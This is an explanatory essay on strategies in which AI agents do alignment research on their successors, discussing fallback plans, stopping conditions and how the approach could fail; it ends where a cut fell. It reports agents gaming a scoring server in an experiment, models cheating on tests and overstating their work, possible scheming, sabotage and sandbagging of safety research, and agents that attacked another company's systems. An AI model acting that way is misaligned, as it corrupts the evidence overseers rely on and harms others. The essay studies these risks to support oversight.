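# Fallback plans and failure conditions in strategies that rely on automated alignment

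## Using AI to align AI, and what a fallback plan must contain

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. In automated alignment research, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps, writing code and running experiments) do a large share of this work, including judging the results. OpenAI and Anthropic are both building such agents because human researchers are few and slow relative to the pace of AI progress. A fallback plan is what a developer will do if automated alignment research fails.

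### The plan, generation by generation

In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build a trustworthy, human-level automated alignment researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem, all within four years (AXRP podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, give a fuller sketch of the plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), drawing on several such proposals. They criticize the plan but describe it fairly.

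Number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1. At the end they produce an overall safety assessment, which is the combined judgement, from all the evidence, of how likely the next model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues write it as a probability:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means an AI covertly and strategically pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that agents rated 95% likely to be safe are safe about 95% of the time. If the estimated probability of safety is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2.

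All of this assumes that Agent 0 is not scheming and that each increase in ability is small enough for Agent N to handle the research that Agent N+1 requires. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

A chain of assessments like this can be fragile even when each one looks reliable. For example, if each of ten assessments independently had a 95% chance of being right, there would be only about a 60% chance that all ten were right. Real assessments would not be independent, because a scheming agent that passed one undetected would help write the next.

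People do less of the work as the chain goes on. In Bowkis and colleagues' sketch, agents first run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and put the safety assessment together. Later the agents invent new research approaches and measures of success, and increasingly write the assessments too, which leaves people in roughly the position of a funding body that reads the results of its grants.

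A developer could use AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts and still keep people in charge of checking the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes having such AI from a full "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound.

### Why developers favour it

Part of the case for automating alignment research is that building a trustworthy automated researcher looks easier than aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Carlsmith argues that it can be no harder, since people who could manage the superintelligence directly could also manage the researcher, and would then have its help. Building the researcher first might also work where the direct approach would fail. Jan Leike, who went on to work on alignment at Anthropic, makes a similar argument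 in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Leike thinks the goal should be a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. Human experts should be able to follow what such a model is doing, because alignment research is their own field. Carlsmith admits that people can dispute how much easier this approach is.

Alignment research is also short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) that Anthropic has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. They suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Their agents beat the human researchers on the one narrow problem they tried.

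Speed is probably the strongest motive for automating safety research. If AI systems help build more capable AI systems while safety work depends on a small number of people, safety falls behind. Carlsmith calls that combination a recipe for disaster unless developers hold capabilities back considerably or little safety work turns out to be needed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the same reason, stating that automation is meant to let safety research keep pace.

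The best outside estimate of that pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded after 11 weeks of study that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up over the following year. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

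The argument from speed is awkward because much the same agents do both capabilities and safety research. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, since an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. But the agents meant to help safety research catch up also speed up the capabilities research it has to catch up with. Whether safety gains on balance depends on how much agent labour a developer devotes to it, and Carlsmith lists too little computing power, staff and time among the ways the plan could fail.

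### How far it has gone

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of creating an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

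By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, overstates this as more than three days of research output per human day. The figure measures how long agents run, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

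OpenAI's data on task success are more informative. The company grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them and measured how often people intervened. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. All these figures cover the whole research organisation, of which alignment is one part.

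Leike's January essay gives a better picture of alignment work. By then Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all of the research code, running standard evaluations mostly by itself, probing other models for misbehaviour and doing most of the transcript reading.

People still have an edge in judgement, though it is shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test using 129 moments at which one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Shown only the work up to that point, the best model proposed a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Those moments were chosen because the researcher had room to improve. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude scored both sets.

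*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) would predict roughly this unevenness. Running alignment experiments suits the abilities that AI is gaining now. Conceptual work, such as deciding what alignment should mean and how to measure it, needs different abilities. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though it is often the hardest part of an experiment.

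The field in late 2026 is still near the early stage of Bowkis and colleagues' sketch. This is good news for anyone who wants a fallback plan, because a developer can carry one out only while its staff understand the research and control the decision to pause, and each generation of agents makes that understanding and control harder to keep.

### Failure conditions, stopping conditions and fallback plans

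The developers do not claim that success is certain. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and each advance contributes to the next. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

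Preparing for failure involves three things that people easily confuse. One is a failure condition, a stated observation that would count as showing that automated alignment research is not working. For example, a developer might announce, "If outside reviewers find a serious mistake in more than one in ten of the AI-run studies behind a safety assessment, our method is not working." This announcement doesn't commit the developer to any response. If reviewers found that many mistakes, the developer could publish the number and still train the next model on schedule.

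A failure condition becomes a stopping condition when it comes with a commitment to halt or delay something, such as "in that case we will not train the next model." A halt only gives the developer time. The fallback plan must set out what the developer will do with that time, whether that means putting people back on the faulty studies, trying another method or giving up on the more capable model.

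A list of alternatives can also lack a condition for switching to them. Carlsmith lists three: never building superintelligence, slowing down or pausing worldwide for long enough that human researchers can do the alignment work, and finding ways to enhance human researchers, at the extreme by emulating human brains on computers. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on a long global pause or on brain emulation. These are serious options, but a company that adopted the whole list would still not know when to stop automating and start on one of them.

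### The five parts of a fallback plan

Medicine has long used this kind of rule. Before a clinical trial begins, investigators are supposed to write down what would make them end it early. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, they should describe any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, and state who will have access to the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop.

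A recent trial of two insertable devices for women with obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that causes incontinence, illustrates the parts of a fallback plan. Its protocol, *Effectiveness and acceptability of two insertable device models for non-surgical management*, sets as its numerical *trigger* a difference between the devices so large that it would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials if they did not really differ. The *evidence* is an interim analysis that the trial's statistician prepares for a safety monitoring board, which also receives reports of serious harm. The *decision-maker* is the board and the investigators together, who meet if the board recommends stopping. The *action* is to discontinue the trial.

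An AI developer's fallback plan needs a fifth part, the *condition for resuming*, because a developer that pauses will nearly always want to start again. Trials seldom need such a rule, since a trial stopped for harm usually ends there. Anthropic reached a similar list when it considered an industry-wide pause, writing that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

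The table gives all five parts, with the invented example from above filled in.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which observation sets the plan in motion | Serious mistakes in more than one in ten of the AI-run studies behind a safety assessment |
| Evidence | Where the observation comes from, and who sees it | Outside reviewers repeat 50 studies picked at random and send the results to the board and the safety committee |
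| Decision-maker | Who rules on whether the trigger applies | A safety committee with no role in training the next model |
| Action | What the developer then does | Training of the next model stops, and human researchers redo the faulty studies |
| Condition for resuming | What must be true before work restarts | A fresh sample shows mistakes in fewer than one in fifty studies, and the committee agrees |

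Filling in the table does not make a plan binding. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment* describes a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after vein treatment. An independent committee approves the trial's stopping boundaries before it sees any unblinded data, but the boundaries are not binding. If the results cross one, the committee may recommend stopping, and a separate steering committee may decline. The trial can also stop for safety at any time, without any statistical criterion. A fallback plan could similarly combine rules set in advance with judgement at the time.

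Medicine doesn't always meet its own standard either. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, found that the guidelines in trial protocols are often vague or missing. Writing a sensible trigger is harder for AI developers, because they can't observe alignment directly the way doctors can count deaths and blood clots. They have to use an alignment proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for alignment, such as an honesty benchmark.

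Still, an imperfect trigger is much better than none. An informal commitment to automated alignment research amounts roughly to "we will try, and reassess if it fails", which specifies none of the five parts. "If it fails" resembles a trigger but doesn't specify what observation would count as failure, and "reassess" postpones the choice of action. "We" could mean the safety team, the chief executive or the board. The sentence also omits what evidence anyone would look at and what would allow work to start again.

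OpenAI's September statement goes a step further. It says that if the company finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond "appropriately including by slowing or stopping" the development or deployment of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The statement doesn't specify what would make a risk unacceptable, what evidence would be needed, who would decide, or when work could resume. Even so, OpenAI paused some training that summer after its agents attacked another company's systems. But flaws in a body of alignment research might be easier to miss than an attack on another company.

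## How automated alignment research can fail, and which failures would be noticed

A trigger is useful only if somebody would know it had been met. Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways the plan could fail. Researchers and their agents might find no way to align the next model, and know it. The agents might sabotage the research. Or the research might contain errors that nobody catches, so that people judge a dangerous model safe. Two more failures belong on their list. Alignment research could work but fall behind capabilities, or the developer could use its AI labour for other things.

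### Finding no solution

If agents and people together can't find a way to align Agent N+1, they will know they have failed. The researchers would notice first, before deployment, when they couldn't produce an assessment showing low risk. A stopping condition suits this case well, because the developer need only promise not to deploy a model without such an assessment.

It is hard to tell when automated alignment research has failed, because work that hasn't succeeded yet looks the same as work that never will, and a good team can nearly always think of something else to try. Leike gives a small example in *Alignment is not solved*. Anthropic spent much of 2025 looking for ways to help people judge AI work on hard tasks without clear right answers. It made little progress and didn't really know why. Leike did not take this as a sign that automated alignment research was in trouble, because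 researchers can measure progress in many other areas of alignment. He may well be right, but a team can respond to almost any setback this way. A stopping condition for this failure therefore needs a deadline, such as the start of the next model's training.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why automated research might not solve alignment. Perhaps no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough. Perhaps the AI systems aren't good enough to do such research, though Carlsmith doubts that this would last, since an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of expert alignment research. Carlsmith worries more that the AI will have the ability but the developer won't manage to use it safely. One cause could be a lack of training examples, because alignment is a young field with few experts. Agents that failed to solve alignment might still produce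 good evidence that the problem is very hard, which would help persuade people to slow down.

### Falling behind, or hardly trying

Even if the agents do good alignment research, the strategy can fail because capabilities advance too quickly. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) points out that the two kinds of research don't have to move at the same speed. Researchers need to solve alignment for a given level of ability by the time a model reaches it, and a developer could miss that deadline even if the problem were solvable. In a reply to comments on the essay, Carlsmith accepted that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

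The safety staff would notice this as a growing list of unanswered questions about the next model. Outsiders would see it only if the developer published the list. A stopping condition could work, such as a rule that training of the next model waits until the assessment of the current one is complete, but it would put the assessors under pressure. When a launch is waiting, the quickest way to catch up is to accept weaker evidence or review it faster, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people who hurry through large amounts of agent-written research to miss more mistakes. Pressure to end a visible delay could therefore lead to errors that go unnoticed.

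A developer might also have capable agents but use them mostly for work other than alignment. AI companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, yet most of their researchers work on capabilities. They would probably divide AI labour in a similar way. They might promise to change priorities once their models become dangerous, but a leading company with a rival a few months behind would face the same competitive pressure then as it does now, and could keep postponing the change.

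This argument isn't conclusive. A constant share of, say, 5% might be enough, because the agents in that share would improve as the problem got harder, but nobody knows what share would suffice. A shortage of computing power could also slow capabilities research more than alignment research because, according to Carlsmith, alignment experiments often need less of it. Carlsmith considers a shortage of resources for alignment extremely serious, and admits to having no clever answer beyond investing the resources. Carlsmith also thinks holding capabilities back would remain important even if automation succeeds, because rushing alignment research while AI capabilities were growing explosively would be very dangerous.

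If too little computing power went to alignment research, whoever allocates it would know at once, because they made the decision. This is also the easiest failure to write a stopping condition for, since a developer can count agent-hours without judging whether anything is aligned. For instance, it might promise not to begin training a new model if alignment work had received less than a fifth of its agents' time over the previous six months. The weak point is the definition of alignment work. Methods for overseeing AI output are also central to capabilities research, as Carlsmith observes, so a company could meet such a quota largely by relabelling what it already does.

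### Sabotage

If the developer's first assessment was wrong and Agent 0 is scheming, it could corrupt the research meant to align its successors. It could also sandbag, which means holding back good research that it is capable of doing. People would notice the missing results but would probably blame the difficulty of the problem, because sandbagging would look just like a failure to find a solution.

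Ordinary review is not designed for either. Carlsmith compares it to checking an employee's code. A review that catches innocent bugs may miss bugs the employee has hidden, but it is still adequate if the employer has good reason to trust the employee. Without that trust, the checks on the code itself have to be much stronger. Physicists and biologists have a good record of telling sound research from unsound, but they have rarely had to do it while many of their colleagues were trying to ruin the field.

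*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, but that auditors have trouble catching sabotage planted by a red team.

An auditor might discover sabotage while reading the agents' records, perhaps long after the research had gone into a safety assessment, or nobody might discover it at all. A developer could sensibly commit to halting all agent-run research after one confirmed case, but a long period without one would be weak evidence of safety, since skilled sabotage would also go undetected. Carlsmith comes close to proposing a fallback for this situation, saying that a developer that seems likely to need scheming AIs for its alignment research should first look for a different plan, such as holding capabilities back.

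### How errors could go undetected

An undetected error is a mistake in alignment research that survives review and makes a dangerous model look safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors are likely even if all the agents and people involved are trying to do good work.

Their argument begins with how alignment is measured. A developer can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm and then wait to see what it does, so researchers depend on proxies for alignment. These include honesty benchmarks, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. According to Leike, Anthropic's best overall measure in January 2026 was an automated audit in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third scores the result, though he called it very imperfect. However good the proxy is, someone still has to judge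 how much a high score reveals about alignment.

People may be bad at making that judgement. Some tasks are crisp, meaning that experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as they can with a mathematical proof. Others are fuzzy, though a fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Nearly anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if few could write down exactly how they know. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. Asking more physicists would not have helped, because they shared the belief. Bowkis and colleagues think that tasks of this kind include deciding what a proxy shows about alignment, choosing which research to pursue, and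 weighing up a large body of evidence.

Training could make this worse, because it rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose reviewers catch nine in ten coding mistakes but only one in ten mistakes of interpretation. An agent trained on their feedback will soon stop making coding mistakes but will have little incentive to stop misinterpreting results, so its remaining errors will mostly be the kind that reviewers miss. Today's models already cheat on tests and overstate what they have finished. People can catch much of this fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to get harder as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

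Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check for such mistakes. Once agents begin to design the measures of alignment as well as optimise against them, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that uses it.

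Human research has errors too. The claim is only that agents' errors will be harder to find, and for now this rests more on reasoning than on data.

### Ten reassuring papers

Even if every study is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N that each give some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the following ones are invented for illustration.

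Suppose that before anyone does the research there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper is certain to come out reassuring if the model is not scheming, and has an even chance of coming out reassuring if it is. Each reassuring paper then halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them halve the odds ten times:

1/4 × 1/1024 = 1/4096, or a chance of about 0.02%

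Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption shared by all ten papers is false, and that in this case they would all have come out reassuring whatever the model was like. The probability that a scheming model would get ten reassuring papers is now

0.1 + (0.9 × 1/1024) ≈ 0.101

instead of about 0.001. The odds of scheming become 1/4 × 0.101, which gives a chance of about 2.5%. The developer has the same ten papers in hand, but the risk is a hundred times higher.

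| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After the first few papers, more papers of the same kind hardly help. Testing the assumption helps a great deal. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.3%. This is a problem for automated research because agents are good at producing more papers. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times to gain confidence in them. Replication protects against flukes, but it doesn't test an assumption that every copy of the model shares.

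The same arithmetic can undermine a stopping condition. Suppose a developer has promised not to deploy any model with more than a 1% chance of scheming. In this example, the model passes if staff put the chance that the shared assumption is false at 3%, and fails if they put it at 5%. Few people could defend one of those guesses against the other. If nobody has noticed the assumption, staff will report a 0.02% chance of scheming and see no reason not to deploy.

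Some evidence suggests that AI systems tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different developers on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. These papers don't measure how often alignment studies fail together, and the models they tested were out of date by late 2026, but they suggest that agreement from a second model is much weaker evidence than agreement from a second person.

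A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* points out that science corrects itself largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related models, did most of the research, the field would lose much of that protection.

Bowkis and colleagues consider some remedies. An agent could pick out a few key papers for people to study closely, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. Alignment researchers could also draw a network showing which claims depend on which, as engineers sometimes do when assessing the safety of other systems, but it could include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

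### Learning from a deployed mistake

Scientists usually recover from errors like these. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment, and then Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, forced physicists to give up the aether. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the first decisive evidence of their error could be a catastrophe.

Griffin describes this as a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show how it will affect a patient, while giving it to the patient is informative but may kill them. Capabilities researchers can move gradually from safe to direct feedback, for example by training an AI to make money in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, then by running a company. The risk rises at each stage, but an irresponsible firm could still fail several times and learn from it. Nobody can deploy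 a misaligned superintelligence, observe the result and adjust the next version. The developer might discover an error only after losing the ability to reverse course.

This is the weakest part of the argument as applied to current models, because developers already release models, find faults and correct them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on models weaker than people, where the risk is low and misbehaviour is often easy to spot. They doubt that the same methods will keep working beyond human level. Leike expects the change to be gradual enough for safeguards to develop along with the models. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may survive a mistake about one and learn from it before the next, but a large jump in ability would remove that margin for error.

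If an error in the safety assessment goes undetected until after the decision to deploy, a stopping condition based on the assessment's conclusion would not help, because the assessment would have concluded that the model was safe. The developer could instead base the condition on how often its review process misses errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose exercises that could measure this. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with agents' help. In another, agents work on a research problem whose answer is known but too recent to be in their training data. A developer could promise to stop relying on its assessments if reviewers missed too many of the planted errors. Planted errors may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one.

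### The case that people can check the work

Carlsmith is more hopeful because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. At the easy end, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tests. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, in which people design experiments, interpret the results and test the predictions that follow. People have a good record of judging such work, helped by data and, in mathematics, by formal proof. They have a much poorer record with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include philosophy, long-range forecasting and some alignment research, such as identifying new dangers or working out an overall strategy.

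Experimental alignment research has advantages over biology or physics, because researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a model and run experiments at computer speed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) supports this with a practical example. Its automated researchers significantly reduced ten known kinds of misbehaviour, as measured by benchmarks set in advance. The paper contrasts this work with the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

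Carlsmith's plan is to automate this kind of research first and use it to make the rest safer. Agents could run many experiments on methods for checking AI work. For example, one AI could argue for a true answer and another for a false one, to test whether a judge who doesn't know the answer at the start ends up believing the true one. Researchers could also plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot them. To learn how far they can trust a model on problems too hard for them to check, they could train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check.

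Sceptics can object that Carlsmith draws the line between ordinary science and conceptual work in the wrong place. One reader who commented on the essay had tried to find out how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and had found very different figures. A scientist can't decide which figures to believe just by taking more measurements, so ordinary science depends on conceptual work too.

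*Automation collapse*, an essay by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, raises a deeper problem with relying on experiments. Suppose an AI invents a new way to train safe models, and people check it only by testing the resulting models. They are then trusting a larger system made up of the AI researcher, its environment and the tests. They need a safety case for that whole system, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that it is safe enough for its use. In particular, they need good reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe model, just as they would if they had invented the training method themselves. To avoid this burden, they would have to check the AI's own arguments, and so would be back to judging work that may be too hard for them.

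The essay doesn't reject automation, which might still make progress much faster. It recommends that developers who plan to check AI-written arguments decide in advance what standard of evidence to apply and who will do the checking. A fallback plan needs the same decisions. The essay also warns of false alarms. An agent looking for misbehaviour might keep rewording a harmless request until one version happened to get past a model's safeguards. This contrived accident could look like evidence of misaligned goals, and a developer with a crude trigger for stopping work might stop because of it.

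Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. Carlsmith agrees that combining different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is at least partly conceptual work, and that a flawed safety case could do far more harm than a failed training run. Carlsmith tentatively thinks that building a trustworthy automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. The argument that experiments can guide the work is strong for the research itself, but much less convincing for the final safety assessment, which has to cover a model's behavior in circumstances that nobody has been able to test.

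### Where failure is visible

Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work, which helps to show where failures would go unnoticed. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking training data for material that would teach bad habits, or by supervising a model while it trains. It relates to empirical research roughly as engineering relates to science.

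Failure is easiest to see in empirical research. If a training method doesn't improve an honesty score, the researchers will know as soon as the experiment ends. But even in empirical research, agents make many small decisions that affect the result. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing another model for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to present its findings. A reviewer who checks only the final score will miss these choices.

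Conceptual work has no comparable signal. If researchers choose a poor measure of alignment, every experiment that uses it may still run perfectly, and the scores may rise for months. Cotton-Barratt considers the lack of a verifiable signal the main reason conceptual research is harder to automate. This lack also makes failure harder to notice, so it is difficult to write a stopping condition that the work itself could trigger.

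Direct alignment work falls in between. Engineers can see whether a model behaves better on their tests, but the value of that improvement depends on the choice of tests. In the most ambitious version, an AI that already cared about being aligned would reflect on its own training and guide it to make itself more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks this could apply the AI's full ability to the problem, but warns that it would be hard to be confident that the AI was aligned enough at the start. If it wasn't, it would still be guiding its own correction, and people might have little independent evidence that anything was wrong.

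The more visible kind of work is also likely to be automated first, which is why Cotton-Barratt wants people to put more effort into specifying what the experiments should measure. The researcher David Demitri Africa similarly forecasts, in a middle scenario, that by mid-2027 people will be able to delegate open-ended experimental work but not a full cycle of research. A developer could therefore have a long record of real experimental successes before it had any good test of its conceptual work, and managers could easily mistake this for evidence that the whole plan was on course.

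## What evidence would show that it is failing

Some of the best evidence on automated alignment research comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In both, a computer could score the agents' work, so a complete failure would have been obvious. The scores rose a great deal, but it is harder to tell how much of that progress would hold outside the experiments.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

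In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues gave agents a small version of a problem people may soon face, which is how to supervise an AI more capable than they are. A weak language model stood in for the people and labelled training examples for a stronger model, getting some of them wrong. The agents had to find a way to train the stronger model on these flawed labels to perform as well as it would have with correct ones. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

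The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's flawed labels, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%, so it scores 0.75.

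Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents may have earned part of that score by exploiting feedback from the test itself. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept whichever version happened to score best, and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment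 Researchers* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, states that the company caught and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

A better test is whether the methods work on tasks the agents had not practised on. According to the summary, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied the method too crudely. The summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

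A developer could turn this kind of test into a failure condition by deciding in advance that a method must keep at least half its score on a new kind of task. The best April method would have narrowly failed on coding, where it scored 0.47, or 48% of its original 0.97, even though it did twice as well as the methods that people had tuned. It would have passed with a threshold of 45%.

Passing a test can also be misleading. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without any help from the teacher. Shortcuts that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside as a check. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

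### Ten known kinds of misbehaviour

For the August experiment, the researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour they already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 took one kind at a time and looked for ways to train it out of a small, openly available model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and a team could work for up to 48 hours. The score came from three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance on three tests of general ability.

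According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. For each of the ten kinds, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the researchers had withheld from the agents. The methods also did well in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to get another to misbehave. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

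These are good checks, but they set a low bar. A method passes the hidden benchmark if it does better than no training, so it could pass after fixing very little. A stricter developer could require the gain on the hidden benchmark to be, say, at least half the gain on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

The agents' advantage over people is less impressive than it sounds. Twenty-eight researchers, averaging two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but they couldn't test and improve it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts,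 so luck inflates it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports both problems and doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

One part of the August work comes close to the plan of having each model help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

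Anthropic announced these results under the title *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*. A later version of the title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the experiment better because the agents fixed problems that people had already identified, defined and built tests for.

The paper lists three ways the approach could fail. Some kinds of misbehaviour are so new or rare that they have no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so testing a fix would take far longer than 30 minutes and alignment would improve more slowly than capabilities. An agent more focused on its score could also manipulate the evaluation or report only its lucky runs.

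To address the gap in benchmarks, the paper suggests training a model on the record of earlier generations to predict which new kinds of misbehaviour the next generation will show. This could give early warning, but the model could learn only from problems that people had noticed.

A narrowing range of methods is another possible warning sign. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the same published technique, and on power-seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Successful experiments with one technique can all share a false assumption. This narrowing would not show up in the scores, because the paper found no relation between how widely the agents searched and how well they did.

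### Counting attempts to cheat

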